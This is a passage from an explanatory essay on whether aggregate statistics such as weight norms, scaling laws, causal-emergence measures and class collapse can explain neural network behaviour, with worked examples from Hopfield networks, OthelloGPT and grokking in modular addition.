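Simon and colleagues report that theorists can explain this arrangement. It minimises the loss when the network is trained with cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, and a slight penalty on large weights. Here the loss and the penalty explain the statistic.

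The collapse of a network's classes is a poor explanation of why it classifies well. On the training pictures, it is close to a restatement, since clusters that are tight and far apart are already almost a correct classification. On new pictures, the explanation should fail the control test. The theory of why classes collapse does not depend on what the pictures show, so a network large enough to memorise random labels should arrange its training examples in the same way, even though it would have learned nothing that helps it recognise another cat.

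Simon and colleagues also describe how classes become better separated from one layer to the next, often in a regular way. This partly shows where in the network the classification happens, but not which image features each layer uses.

### Learning mechanics and questions of meaning

Simon and colleagues draw on many of these results to argue for learning mechanics. They treat simplified cases, such as infinitely wide or purely linear networks, as steps towards a theory of realistic ones. Many theorists believe that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the discretisation hypothesis. They add that finding a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained in any other way would refute it.

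They acknowledge that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning on its own. Their example is telling dogs from cats, which people needed deep learning for because nobody can write down a formula that does it from pixel brightness. Such a theory could predict how fast a classifier learns, and how its neurons are distributed after training, without identifying any part of the network that detects whiskers.

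The deep linear network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and a person may well recognise one of them as the difference between animals and plants. But the equation contains only the pattern's strength, so somebody has to look at the pattern and interpret it to find meaning in the data's statistics. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems, and they look to mechanistic interpretability for questions about what a component represents.

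### Scaling laws without a derivation

Scaling laws, the best-known statistical regularities in AI, predict a model's loss far better than they explain it. For example, if loss falls as N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, a model ten times larger has 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of the smaller one's loss. A developer can measure the exponent on small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

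By Woodward's standard, a scaling law explains something because it predicts what the loss would have been had the developers trained a larger model, and they can check the prediction by training one. It doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law, or why the exponent has the value it does. In this way it resembles Balmer's formula for hydrogen, which gave the right wavelengths decades before anybody could derive them.

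Simon and colleagues mention candidate explanations based on how many dimensions the data effectively vary along, how networks pack many features into a limited number of neurons, and power laws already present in the tasks. The architecture and the training algorithm may also play a part. Producing some power law therefore does little to support any one theory, because the competing theories produce one too.

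A better test is whether a theory can predict the exponent from measurements of the data and the architecture. No theory yet does this reliably for realistic networks, although Simon and colleagues report recent progress. Interventions could also distinguish the candidate explanations. If the exponent depends only on the data, changing the training algorithm should not affect it, and changing the data should shift it by a predictable amount.

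### Weight norms, spectra and Simpson's paradox

Many researchers have also looked for a number that predicts how well a trained network will generalise. One candidate is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Another is based on the spectrum of each layer's weights. Simon and colleagues mention studies by Martin and Mahoney, who found that the spectra of trained networks have heavy tails, meaning a few unusually large values, and that statistics of these spectra correlate with performance. Like other statistics over weights, such a number passes the independence test, and it may be useful for choosing between models.

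A correlation across many networks depends on which networks one includes. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 image classifiers, varying the training settings systematically, and some well-known measures did surprisingly badly. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues replied that averaging results over many settings can itself hide failures. They argued for testing whether a measure holds up in every setting, which is a strict version of the transfer test.

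Suppose somebody measures four networks and obtains the following invented results.

| Network | Weight norm | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, A | 10 | 8% |
| Shallow, B | 12 | 6% |
| Deep, A | 20 | 14% |
| Deep, B | 22 | 12% |

Across all four networks, those with larger norms tend to have larger errors, but among networks of the same depth, the one with the larger norm has the smaller error. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the deep networks have both larger norms and larger errors than the shallow ones. A developer who relied on the overall trend and reduced the norm of a deep network might well increase its error.

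In 2021, Martin and Mahoney found a reversal of this sort in networks from a contest to predict generalisation. Measures of the weights' scale, such as norms, predicted well across the whole collection but could do badly among networks of equal depth that differed in their training settings. Measures of the shape of the weights' spectrum predicted well at each depth but could do badly when the analysis mixed depths.

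Separating the networks by depth removes one source of confusion, but it doesn't establish that the norm or the spectrum causes good generalisation. Testing that would require changing the statistic and seeing whether the error changes. This is hard to do cleanly because the effect of increasing the norm depends on which weights one changes and how. In the network with one hidden neuron, going from w = v = 1 to w = 10 and v = 0.1 raises the norm from about 1.4 to 10 and leaves every prediction the same, while other changes that raise the norm by the same amount would ruin its predictions.

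## When a coarse description can do without the details

A network's weight norm is a poor guide to its behaviour partly because networks with the same norm can behave very differently. A coarse variable can replace the details only if all the detailed states it groups together lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. It then screens off the details:

P(next | coarse, detail) = P(next | coarse)

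"Next" is whatever one wants to predict. The left side is its probability given both the coarse variable and the detailed state, and the right side is its probability given the coarse variable alone. If the two are equal for every detailed state, the details don't improve the prediction.

### Merging two states

Suppose a system moves at random between three states, A1, A2 and B. At each step, it has a 0.3 probability of moving to B from either A1 or A2. We can merge A1 and A2 into a single state A that leads to B with probability 0.3. If we know the system is in A, finding out whether it is in A1 or A2 doesn't help us predict whether it will move to B next.

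Suppose instead that A2 leads to B with probability 0.5. If the system is equally likely to be in A1 or A2, the merged state leads to B with probability 0.4. If it is in A1 nine times out of ten, the probability is 0.32. The prediction therefore depends on how likely the system is to be in A1 rather than A2, which the merged description leaves out.

The system's past also starts to affect the chance of its next move. Suppose the system never switches directly between A1 and A2, and starts with an even chance of being in either. If it is still in A after one step, it is more likely to be in A1, because it leaves A2 more often. The chance that it moves to B next is then about 0.38, not 0.4. Mathematicians call a grouping lumpable if the merged system's past does not affect its next move in this way.

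A merged system can lack memory even though the details still matter. Suppose state A merges A1, which leads to B with probability 0.3, and A2, which leads to B with probability 0.5. Whenever the system enters or stays in A, a fair coin toss decides between the two. The merged state then always leads to B with probability 0.4, and a long record of merged states would look self-contained. But someone who could see that the system was in A1 would correctly predict 0.3, and a researcher who forced it into A2 would find 0.5. So the fact that a coarse variable predicts itself well doesn't establish that it screens off the details.

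Screening off also depends on what one wants to predict. The average squared speed of gas molecules screens off their individual speeds for predicting pressure, but not for predicting which molecule will hit the wall next. A description that puts every state into one group screens off the details trivially, because it leaves nothing to predict.

### Effective information

Even when screening off allows us to drop the details, we may gain nothing by doing so. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a coarse description can capture a system's causes better than a detailed one. They measured this with effective information, which is the mutual information, in bits, between a system's state and its next state when the system is set to each of its states equally often. It is high if each state reliably leads to a different next state, and low if the transitions are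 noisy or many states lead to the same one.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with eight states. Seven of them move at random among themselves, each with probability 1/7, and the eighth always stays put. If one sets all eight equally often, each also follows equally often, so the uncertainty about the next state is 3 bits. Setting the system to one of the seven leaves log₂7, or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty, while setting it to the eighth leaves none. The effective information is therefore

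3 − (7/8) × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits

If we group the seven restless states into one, the system has two states and each always leads to itself. The effective information is now 1 bit. Hoel and his colleagues call such an increase causal emergence. The gap widens in larger systems. With 999 restless states and one fixed state, the detailed description has about 0.01 bits and the grouped one still has 1 bit.

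A coarse description can have more effective information than a detailed one even when the system isn't random. Hoel also describes six deterministic logic gates whose different states often lead to the same next state. They have 2.43 bits of effective information when described in detail and 3 bits after grouping. This case is closer to a trained neural network, which usually computes its internal activity deterministically but gives many inputs the same answer.

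### Where the extra information comes from

The calculations that give 0.54 and 1 differ in both the description and the interventions. Setting each of the eight states equally often gives the fixed state an eighth of the interventions, while setting each of the two groups equally often gives it half. The table separates these two differences.

| How often one sets each state | Information in the detailed description | Information in the grouped description |
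|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each of the two groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Grouping the states makes no difference in either row, so the whole gain comes from setting the fixed state more often. In general, leaving out detail cannot increase mutual information if the interventions stay the same.

Hoel avoids using the frequencies with which states naturally occur for the same reason that the experimenter in a randomised trial decides how many patients get the drug. The result then doesn't depend on how popular the drug was beforehand. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) adds that each level needs its own frequencies, since otherwise the strength of a light switch's effect would depend on how many atoms the switch contains. These are good reasons for letting researchers choose their interventions, but they don't show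 that a difference between two such choices is a difference in how much the levels cause.

Effective information can also be higher for groupings that don't screen off the details. In another three-state example, B always leads to itself, A1 never leads to B, and A2 leads to B with probability 0.2. The remaining probability is split evenly between A1 and A2. The effective information is about 0.73 bits in detail and about 0.76 bits after merging A1 and A2 into A. But "setting the system to A" now has no definite effect. Hoel's rule averages over A1 and A2 and gives a 10% chance of B, which is true of neither state.

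Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the same problem with total cholesterol. Raising either of two kinds of cholesterol raises the total, but the two kinds have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total is ambiguous. The intervention test checks averages over neurons for the same ambiguity. Some of the stricter definitions of a valid coarse model in Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* rule out this ambiguity by not letting a convenient choice of distribution hide the differences.

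Searching for the best grouping also makes it easier to be misled by chance. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and if researchers have to estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, the grouping with the highest score will rank first partly by luck.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, responds to several of these objections. The new theory starts from two simpler quantities. A cause c is sufficient for an effect e to the degree P(e | c), and necessary to the degree that e would not occur without c:

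necessity = 1 − P(e | other causes, not c)

Hoel averages these over the whole system, or uses closely related measures based on uncertainty. A coarse description shows causal emergence if it scores higher on the two together than the detailed one. He still recommends setting all states equally often but no longer requires it, because gains can also appear when states occur at their natural frequencies. *Consilience in Causation* supports this, finding such gains under more than a dozen measures of causation, of which effective information was the most conservative.

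Hoel now also discards groupings that misrepresent how the detailed system develops over time, which deals with much of the problem of ambiguous groupings. Instead of looking for a single best level, he merges states step by step and credits each level with whatever it adds to the score, so a computer's circuits, machine code and applications could all contribute.

The uncertainty-based score equals effective information divided by log₂n, where n is the number of states, when all states are set equally often. In the eight-state example it rises from 0.18 to 1. This division can produce a gain by itself. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its own block. Both the detailed and the grouped description have 1 bit of effective information, so the old theory finds no causal emergence, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1 after grouping. Hoel considers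 it an advantage that the new score detects such cases. Another interpretation is that the grouped description gives the same information about what happens next with fewer irrelevant distinctions. That is a merit in an explanation, but it is a weaker claim than that the blocks have more causal influence than their members.

### Closure

A different approach is to ask only whether a level is self-contained. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

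They define three kinds of closure, including informational and causal closure. A level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does, so the coarse history screens off the detailed one. To define causal closure, they group together all the detailed pasts that give the same forecast for the coarse level. The level is causally closed if its coarse past alone determines which group the detailed past belongs to. They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, although causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if researchers observe the full system.

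Computational closure is a weaker condition than informational closure. To test for it, one builds the smallest machine that reproduces the behaviour of the detailed system, and the smallest that reproduces the behaviour of the coarse one. Computational closure holds if merging states of the detailed machine gives the coarse machine. The coin-toss example is computationally closed, since merging A1 and A2 gives a machine with the states A and B, but it is not informationally closed, because knowing that the system is in A1, and not just in A, improves the forecast.

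Some closed levels are uninteresting. If one part of a system is pure noise, nothing predicts it, so the details can't predict it any better than its own past does. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases by the fact that the resulting machine has only one state.

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarse description is valid, not that it contributes anything. Liu and Zhang (2026) likewise note in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that collapsing all states into one satisfies consistency requirements. They define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen grouping, and add that the best grouping may not be unique and may not show emergence. In one example, grouping a network's 450 nodes into nine communities raised three measures of cohesion, but the same reduction in another network lowered all three.

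Closure is nonetheless the more useful idea for judging an aggregate statistic. A researcher who proposes that an average explains a behaviour has already chosen the coarse variable. She still needs to know whether different detailed states with the same average lead to the same behaviour, and she couldn't learn that from a higher score for the average.

### An average that screens off single neurons

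In at least one kind of neural network, a weighted average over neurons does screen off the neurons. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, analyses Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recover them from incomplete or noisy versions. Each neuron has the value 1 or −1, and the probability of its next value depends on a weighted sum of all the others. To store a pattern q₁, …, qₙ, one gives the connection between neurons i and j the weight qᵢqⱼ/n. The weighted sum for neuron i then comes to

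qᵢZ, where Z = (q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ)/n

and x₁, …, xₙ are the neurons' current values. (Neurons don't connect to themselves, which adds a small correction that disappears as the network grows.) Every neuron's next value depends on the others only through Z, so Z screens them off. If the network stores several patterns, each has its own average, and together these averages determine which pattern the network is likely to recover.

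The plain average of the neurons doesn't work. Suppose the stored pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1). Z is 1 when the network's state matches the pattern exactly and 0 when the state is (1, −1, 1, −1), but the plain average is 0 in both cases. Z distinguishes the two states because it weights each neuron by its value in the stored pattern, which keeps the relevant information about how the values are arranged.

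Rosas traces the result to a symmetry. If two neurons have the same value in every stored pattern, swapping their current values doesn't affect what happens next, except that their later values are swapped too. This is Wimsatt's condition on rearrangement, restricted to neurons that play the same role. In simulations with 400 neurons that stored rotated and reflected letters, groupings based on such symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. However, Hopfield networks are much simpler than language models, and a known formula sets their weights. In most trained networks, researchers would have to discover which average to take and then show that, once it is known, the remaining details don't improve predictions.

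### The exclusion argument

Even a coarse variable that screens off the details might be causally idle. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this problem for mental states, but his argument applies equally to averages:

1. A coarse state can't change unless the detailed state underneath it changes.
2. The detailed state is already sufficient to cause the effect.
3. Effects don't normally have two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment.
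4. The coarse state is not identical to the detailed state.
5. So the coarse state doesn't cause the effect.

If the activations of a million neurons are enough to make a model answer "579", their average seems to have no additional effect on the answer.

One influential reply is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect depends on and leave out what makes no difference. Stephen Yablo illustrated this in 1992 with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle, the scarlet colour is sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so redness is the better candidate for the cause.

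Christian List and Peter Menzies made the idea more precise in 2009. On their account, C makes a difference to E if E occurs when C does, and E would not have occurred had C been absent. The triangle's being red meets this test for the pigeon's pecking. Its being scarlet does not, because if the triangle hadn't been scarlet it might well have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. The coarse cause thus excludes the detailed one, contrary to what Kim's argument suggests. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet things, the result would be reversed. Which cause excludes the other therefore depends on the facts about the system, not on a general principle.

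Kim's defenders can answer that this is an account of explanation, and that the physical causation still happens at the lower level. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues similarly against Hoel that every intervention on a coarse state is also an intervention on some detailed state, so a higher score for the coarse description doesn't show that the coarse state has new causal power. He thinks effective information identifies descriptions that explain better, which is valuable but more modest.

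Aaronson's *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* presents Hoel's earlier work as a claim that reductionism is false. Hoel now states that causal emergence can occur in systems that are fully reducible to their parts. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room was necessary for that reading. The exact state of all the air particles predicts the reading but wasn't necessary for it, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same one.

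An aggregate statistic can explain a behaviour without having causal powers beyond those of the components, but it must be proportional to the behaviour, and many averages aren't. If activations with the same average sometimes produce "579" and sometimes "580", the average is too coarse, and a more detailed description would do better on List and Menzies' test.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have turned these ideas into an experiment. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger (not the Geiger who worked with Rosas) and colleagues asked when a simple algorithm is a correct coarse description of a network. They required the two to give the same answers, and the network's internal states to respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do.

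Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. She has also found a group of neurons that might represent S. She can test this as follows:

- Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and note the answer, 6.
- Run it on 4 + 5 + 6 and record the activity of the chosen neurons, which should represent S = 9.
- Run it on 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.

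If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. Activity recorded from 2 + 7 should also have the same effect as activity from 4 + 5, because both represent S = 9. The experiment therefore uses intervention to test whether different detailed states can be merged.

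S is a coarse variable, but it needn't be an average over neurons or be located in particular ones. In later work, Geiger and colleagues used a training procedure to search for a rotation of the network's activity in which a variable such as S occupies a few directions. This helps because single neurons often aren't a network's natural parts, but it also gives the researcher much more freedom to find a mapping that works.

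The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping between network and algorithm to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. This works because if every input produces slightly different activity, the activity identifies the input completely. A complicated enough mapping can then work out the algorithm's state from the input by itself, and can find activity that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

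They also showed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a flexible mapping, the models matched the algorithm on 100% of the interventions, but the match didn't explain an ability to do the task, because they couldn't do it.

This is a failure of the control test, and it resembles the problem of choosing whichever grouping has the highest effective information. Researchers can limit it by allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations, and by checking that the same method fails on random networks. Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction to simple mappings has to be justified by evidence that networks store information in that simple form. Without it, a failed match may only mean that the network stores the variable in a more complicated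 way.

### The Othello-playing transformer

The best-known test case is a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained it only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "D3, C5". It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The legal moves depend only on the current position and whose turn it is, not on the order of the earlier moves, and many different games lead to the same position. A network could find the legal moves by tracking the board, but it could also rely on statistical associations between moves.

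Li and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the transformer's activity. The probes misclassified fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes on an untrained transformer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the transformer may not use it. So the researchers changed the activity until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves became the legal ones for the altered board. The predictions averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 when the researchers left the activity unchanged. The method worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game.

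These first probes were nonlinear, so they may have done some of the computation themselves. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a weighted sum of activations was enough to read each square, provided that the probe distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. Adding a suitable direction to the activations changed the predicted moves to match the altered board. As in the Hopfield network, the successful coarse variables are weighted sums over components, here with different weights for each square. A plain average of the same activations would reveal almost nothing about the board.

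In a 2024 post titled *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and other researchers reported that the transformer works out the board by combining many narrow rules instead of using one compact algorithm. One such rule might be that a square is still empty if the move there hasn't been played yet.

The two findings are compatible because the interventions concern what happens after the transformer has represented the board, while the heuristics concern how it arrives at that representation. But the heuristics limit how far the coarse description applies. They may misrepresent the board after unusual sequences of moves, and the transformer's predictions would then depend on the order of the moves as well as on the board.

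Vafa and colleagues tested for such failures in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If a network has merged all the games that lead to the same position, it should allow the same continuations after each of them, and it should distinguish games that lead to different positions. A transformer trained on randomly generated legal games did well on both tests. One trained on championship games did much worse, although most of its predicted moves were legal. "It tracks the board" is therefore a good coarse description of the first network but a poor one of the second, even though they have the same design and score fairly similarly on an ordinary test of legal moves.

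### Causal emergence measured during training

Researchers have also begun to measure causal emergence while networks learn. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used a network of 500 neurons with fixed connections. Training adjusted a narrow layer that read from these neurons, and a final step turned that layer's output into a prediction. The network had to predict the next value of a ten-dimensional signal generated by a simple three-dimensional system, such as the equations of a chaotic weather model.

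The network fitted its training data without the narrow layer, but it needed the layer to handle rotated versions of the same systems and systems it hadn't encountered. Removing the layer is an intervention, so this result is good evidence that forcing the network to compress the signal helped it generalise.

The evidence about emergence is less direct. Rajpal and Goodman summarised the narrow layer by three coarse variables, V, and compared how well V predicts its own next value with how well each of the 500 neurons, Y₁ to Y₅₀₀, predicts it alone:

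Ψ = I(V; next V) − [I(Y₁; next V) + … + I(Y₅₀₀; next V)]

Unlike Hoel's effective information, Ψ uses the states that occur during normal operation and doesn't require setting the system to particular states. Ψ first dropped and then rose while the prediction error fell steadily. Networks with a higher Ψ after training tended to generalise better. The researchers found a similar fall and rise in recordings from the brains of eight rats that were learning a maze.

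Ψ needs to be interpreted with caution because it subtracts the same information repeatedly when neurons share it. Suppose V carries 1 bit about its next value, and 500 neurons all carry the same 0.01 bits about that value. The neurons jointly provide only 0.01 bits, but the formula subtracts 0.01 for each neuron, or 5 bits in total, and gives −4. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, explain that the measure therefore often misses emergence in large systems. They propose corrections that add the shared information back, the simplest of which gives 0.99 in this example. Rajpal and Goodman use the uncorrected measure to compare networks and stages of training, so a rise in Ψ might mean that V became more predictable or only that the neurons shared less information.

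The measure is also closely related to the task. The network uses the narrow layer to predict the next signal, so good performance depends largely on V predicting its own next value well. When the researchers separated the two parts of Ψ, better prediction from V went with lower error, as expected. After accounting for this, they found that networks whose single neurons predicted V less well also had lower error. This second result is more informative because the task doesn't imply that information should be spread across many neurons.

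Nobody has yet tested whether changing Ψ while holding the rest of the network fixed changes generalisation. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

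## Explanation by mechanism compared with explanation by statistics

Researchers have explained grokking in one kind of small network both by the network's mechanism and by statistics over its weights, so the two explanations can be compared directly. A network that groks first fits its training examples, and starts getting new examples right only after thousands more passes through the data.

The standard task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used 113 instead of 12, so 57 + 80 is 137 − 113 = 24. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for most of the first 10,000 passes through the training data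 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. The network first maps each number to a position on a circle. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the 113 numbers go round the circle once, in order. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one. The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle.

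Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention heads and neurons do this, approximately, with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Wrapping around at 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a score of

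cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is largest when c is the right answer.

One frequency is not enough to pick out the right answer reliably. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

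Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the neurons with short formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The neurons' activity affects the output mainly through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

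### A gradual change behind a sudden jump

Because they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could define two measures to track its growth during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its outputs, so it falls as the rotation circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the circuit.

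| Passes through the data | What changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell | The network memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but loss on new pairs stayed high | The rotation circuit formed |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loss on new pairs dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply | The memorised answers disappeared |

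The circuit had therefore formed well before the network did well on new pairs. Steady growth in the circuit can produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose that, on a new pair, the circuit adds G to the score of the right answer, while what remains of memorisation adds 6 to the score of a wrong one. As G grows steadily from 0 to 10, the network's answer changes from wrong to right when G passes 6. If memorisation interferes about equally with most new pairs, most answers change at about the same time.

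Restricted and excluded loss are aggregate statistics because both average over inputs. But researchers can compute them only after finding out which frequencies the finished network uses, and these can differ from one random start to another. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Their measures explain the jump in hindsight, and they give more information about what the network had learned by a given moment than about why it learned it then.

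### Weight norm and the length of the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay without mentioning rotations. In their account, networks that generalise have a weight norm near some critical value w_c, while networks that only fit the training data exist at all larger norms. A network with large weights quickly finds a memorising solution nearby. After that, the training loss is almost zero and hardly moves the weights any more. What still moves them is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks the norm at a rate γ, going from w₀ to w_c takes a time of

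t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

For a network that starts at twice the critical norm, this is about 69 steps for γ = 0.01 and 693 for γ = 0.001.

Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the norm. Networks that classify handwritten digits don't normally grok, but one did when the researchers enlarged its starting weights and cut its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. Similar changes produced weaker delays in networks that judged film reviews. The researchers also almost eliminated grokking in an arithmetic task by keeping the norm small. The norm therefore passes the intervention test as an explanation of the delay.

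*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that, when the weight norm is free to change, networks generalise once it reaches a value that varies by only 1 to 2% across a twofold range of training-set sizes. Networks whose norm was held above this value still generalised, but later, and the delay followed a power law with an exponent of about 7.5. If the delay grows as that power of the ratio between the norm and its critical value, a norm 10% too high roughly doubles it. This corrects the earlier picture in *Omnigrok*, because a large norm slows generalisation without making it impossible. Generalisation can still appear impossible if an experiment stops too early.

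*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) instead lets weight decay shrink the norm. It derives a delay proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms of the memorising and the generalising network, and reports a correlation of 0.91 between the delay and this logarithm over 293 training runs. This doesn't contradict the power law, which applies when the norm is held fixed. However, the formula includes the norm of the network after it has generalised, so it can forecast the delay only if somebody can work out that norm beforehand.

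The 293 runs included modular multiplication and sparse parity, a task whose answer depends on whether an odd number of a few chosen inputs are 1. The power-law delay carried over only partly to sparse parity. Such a law can hold for several tasks because it doesn't depend on how the network solves them, but for the same reason it can't explain what the network does once it has generalised.

### How many examples the network needs

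In *Omnigrok*, the important variable is a single number for the whole network. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) chose a variable that depends on how the network's numbers are arranged. They call their account an effective theory, a physicists' term for a simplified model that keeps only a few variables.

Their main example is a network that learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It gives each number i an adjustable vector Eᵢ, adds the vectors of the two numbers in a sum, and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also answer 14 to 5 + 9, even if that pair was not in the training data. The researchers counted what fraction of all such possible equalities held, and the accuracy they predicted from the vectors agreed well with the accuracy they measured.

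This fraction is an aggregate statistic, but it isn't an average of the vectors. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the positions of 0 and 3 have the same sum as those of 1 and 2. If 2 and 3 swap positions, the sums become 2 and 4. The mean and spread of the positions stay the same, but a decoder can no longer transfer what it learned about 1 + 2 to 0 + 3.

The theory also predicts how much training data the network needs. Any two training pairs with the same sum impose one equality on the vectors. With enough pairs, the equalities force the vectors to be evenly spaced along a line. Liu and colleagues calculated that this becomes likely when the training set contains about 40% of all pairs, and real networks showed a transition at about the same point. The theory correctly predicted that networks learn faster with more data, but it did not predict the exact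 number of steps, perhaps because it leaves out the decoder.

### Why the network gives up its memorised answers

A network that already gets every training example right can still switch from memorising to generalising. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest that this happens because the general method is more efficient, meaning that it gives more confident answers for the same weight norm. They assume that the network contains a circuit for each method and that the general one develops more slowly. Even when all the answers are right, more confident answers lower the loss, while weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours the more efficient circuit.

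Memorising takes more weight for each additional example, while a general circuit takes the same weight for any number of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes 0.02 units of weight per example and the general circuit takes 40 units in total. The general circuit then takes less weight than memorising when there are more than 2,000 examples.

Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two effects that nobody had reported. To test the first, ungrokking, they trained a network on all pairs until it had generalised fully, and then continued training on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, the network's accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, even though it had seen no new examples. As the theory predicts, the critical size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The second effect was late and only partial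 generalisation, which they expected when the two circuits were about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size clearly showed this, including one that ended at 83% accuracy.

This explanation needs both a statistic, weight norm, and a mechanism, since the theory divides the norm between circuits. To measure the efficiency of the general circuit alone, Varma and colleagues needed networks without memorisation. They identified these by checking that more than 95% of the output's size came from the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues had found. The total norm would have been a poor guide to ungrokking. If the theory is right, the network goes back to memorising because memorising takes less norm when the data are few, so a lower norm can also accompany worse generalisation.

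The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, whereas some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias, which would make their account incomplete but not wrong. They also do not explain why the general circuit develops more slowly. *Omnigrok* attributes this to large starting weights in tasks such as digit recognition, but Varma and colleagues expect a different cause in arithmetic.

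Apart from such disagreements, the accounts mostly explain different things. The rotation circuit explains why the trained network gives 24 as the answer to 57 + 80. Weight norm and weight decay explain how long the network takes to learn to do this. The effective theory explains how many examples a simpler network needs, and circuit efficiency explains why training replaces one working method with another. Someone who asks why the network "can add" may want any of these explanations.

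### The clock and the pizza

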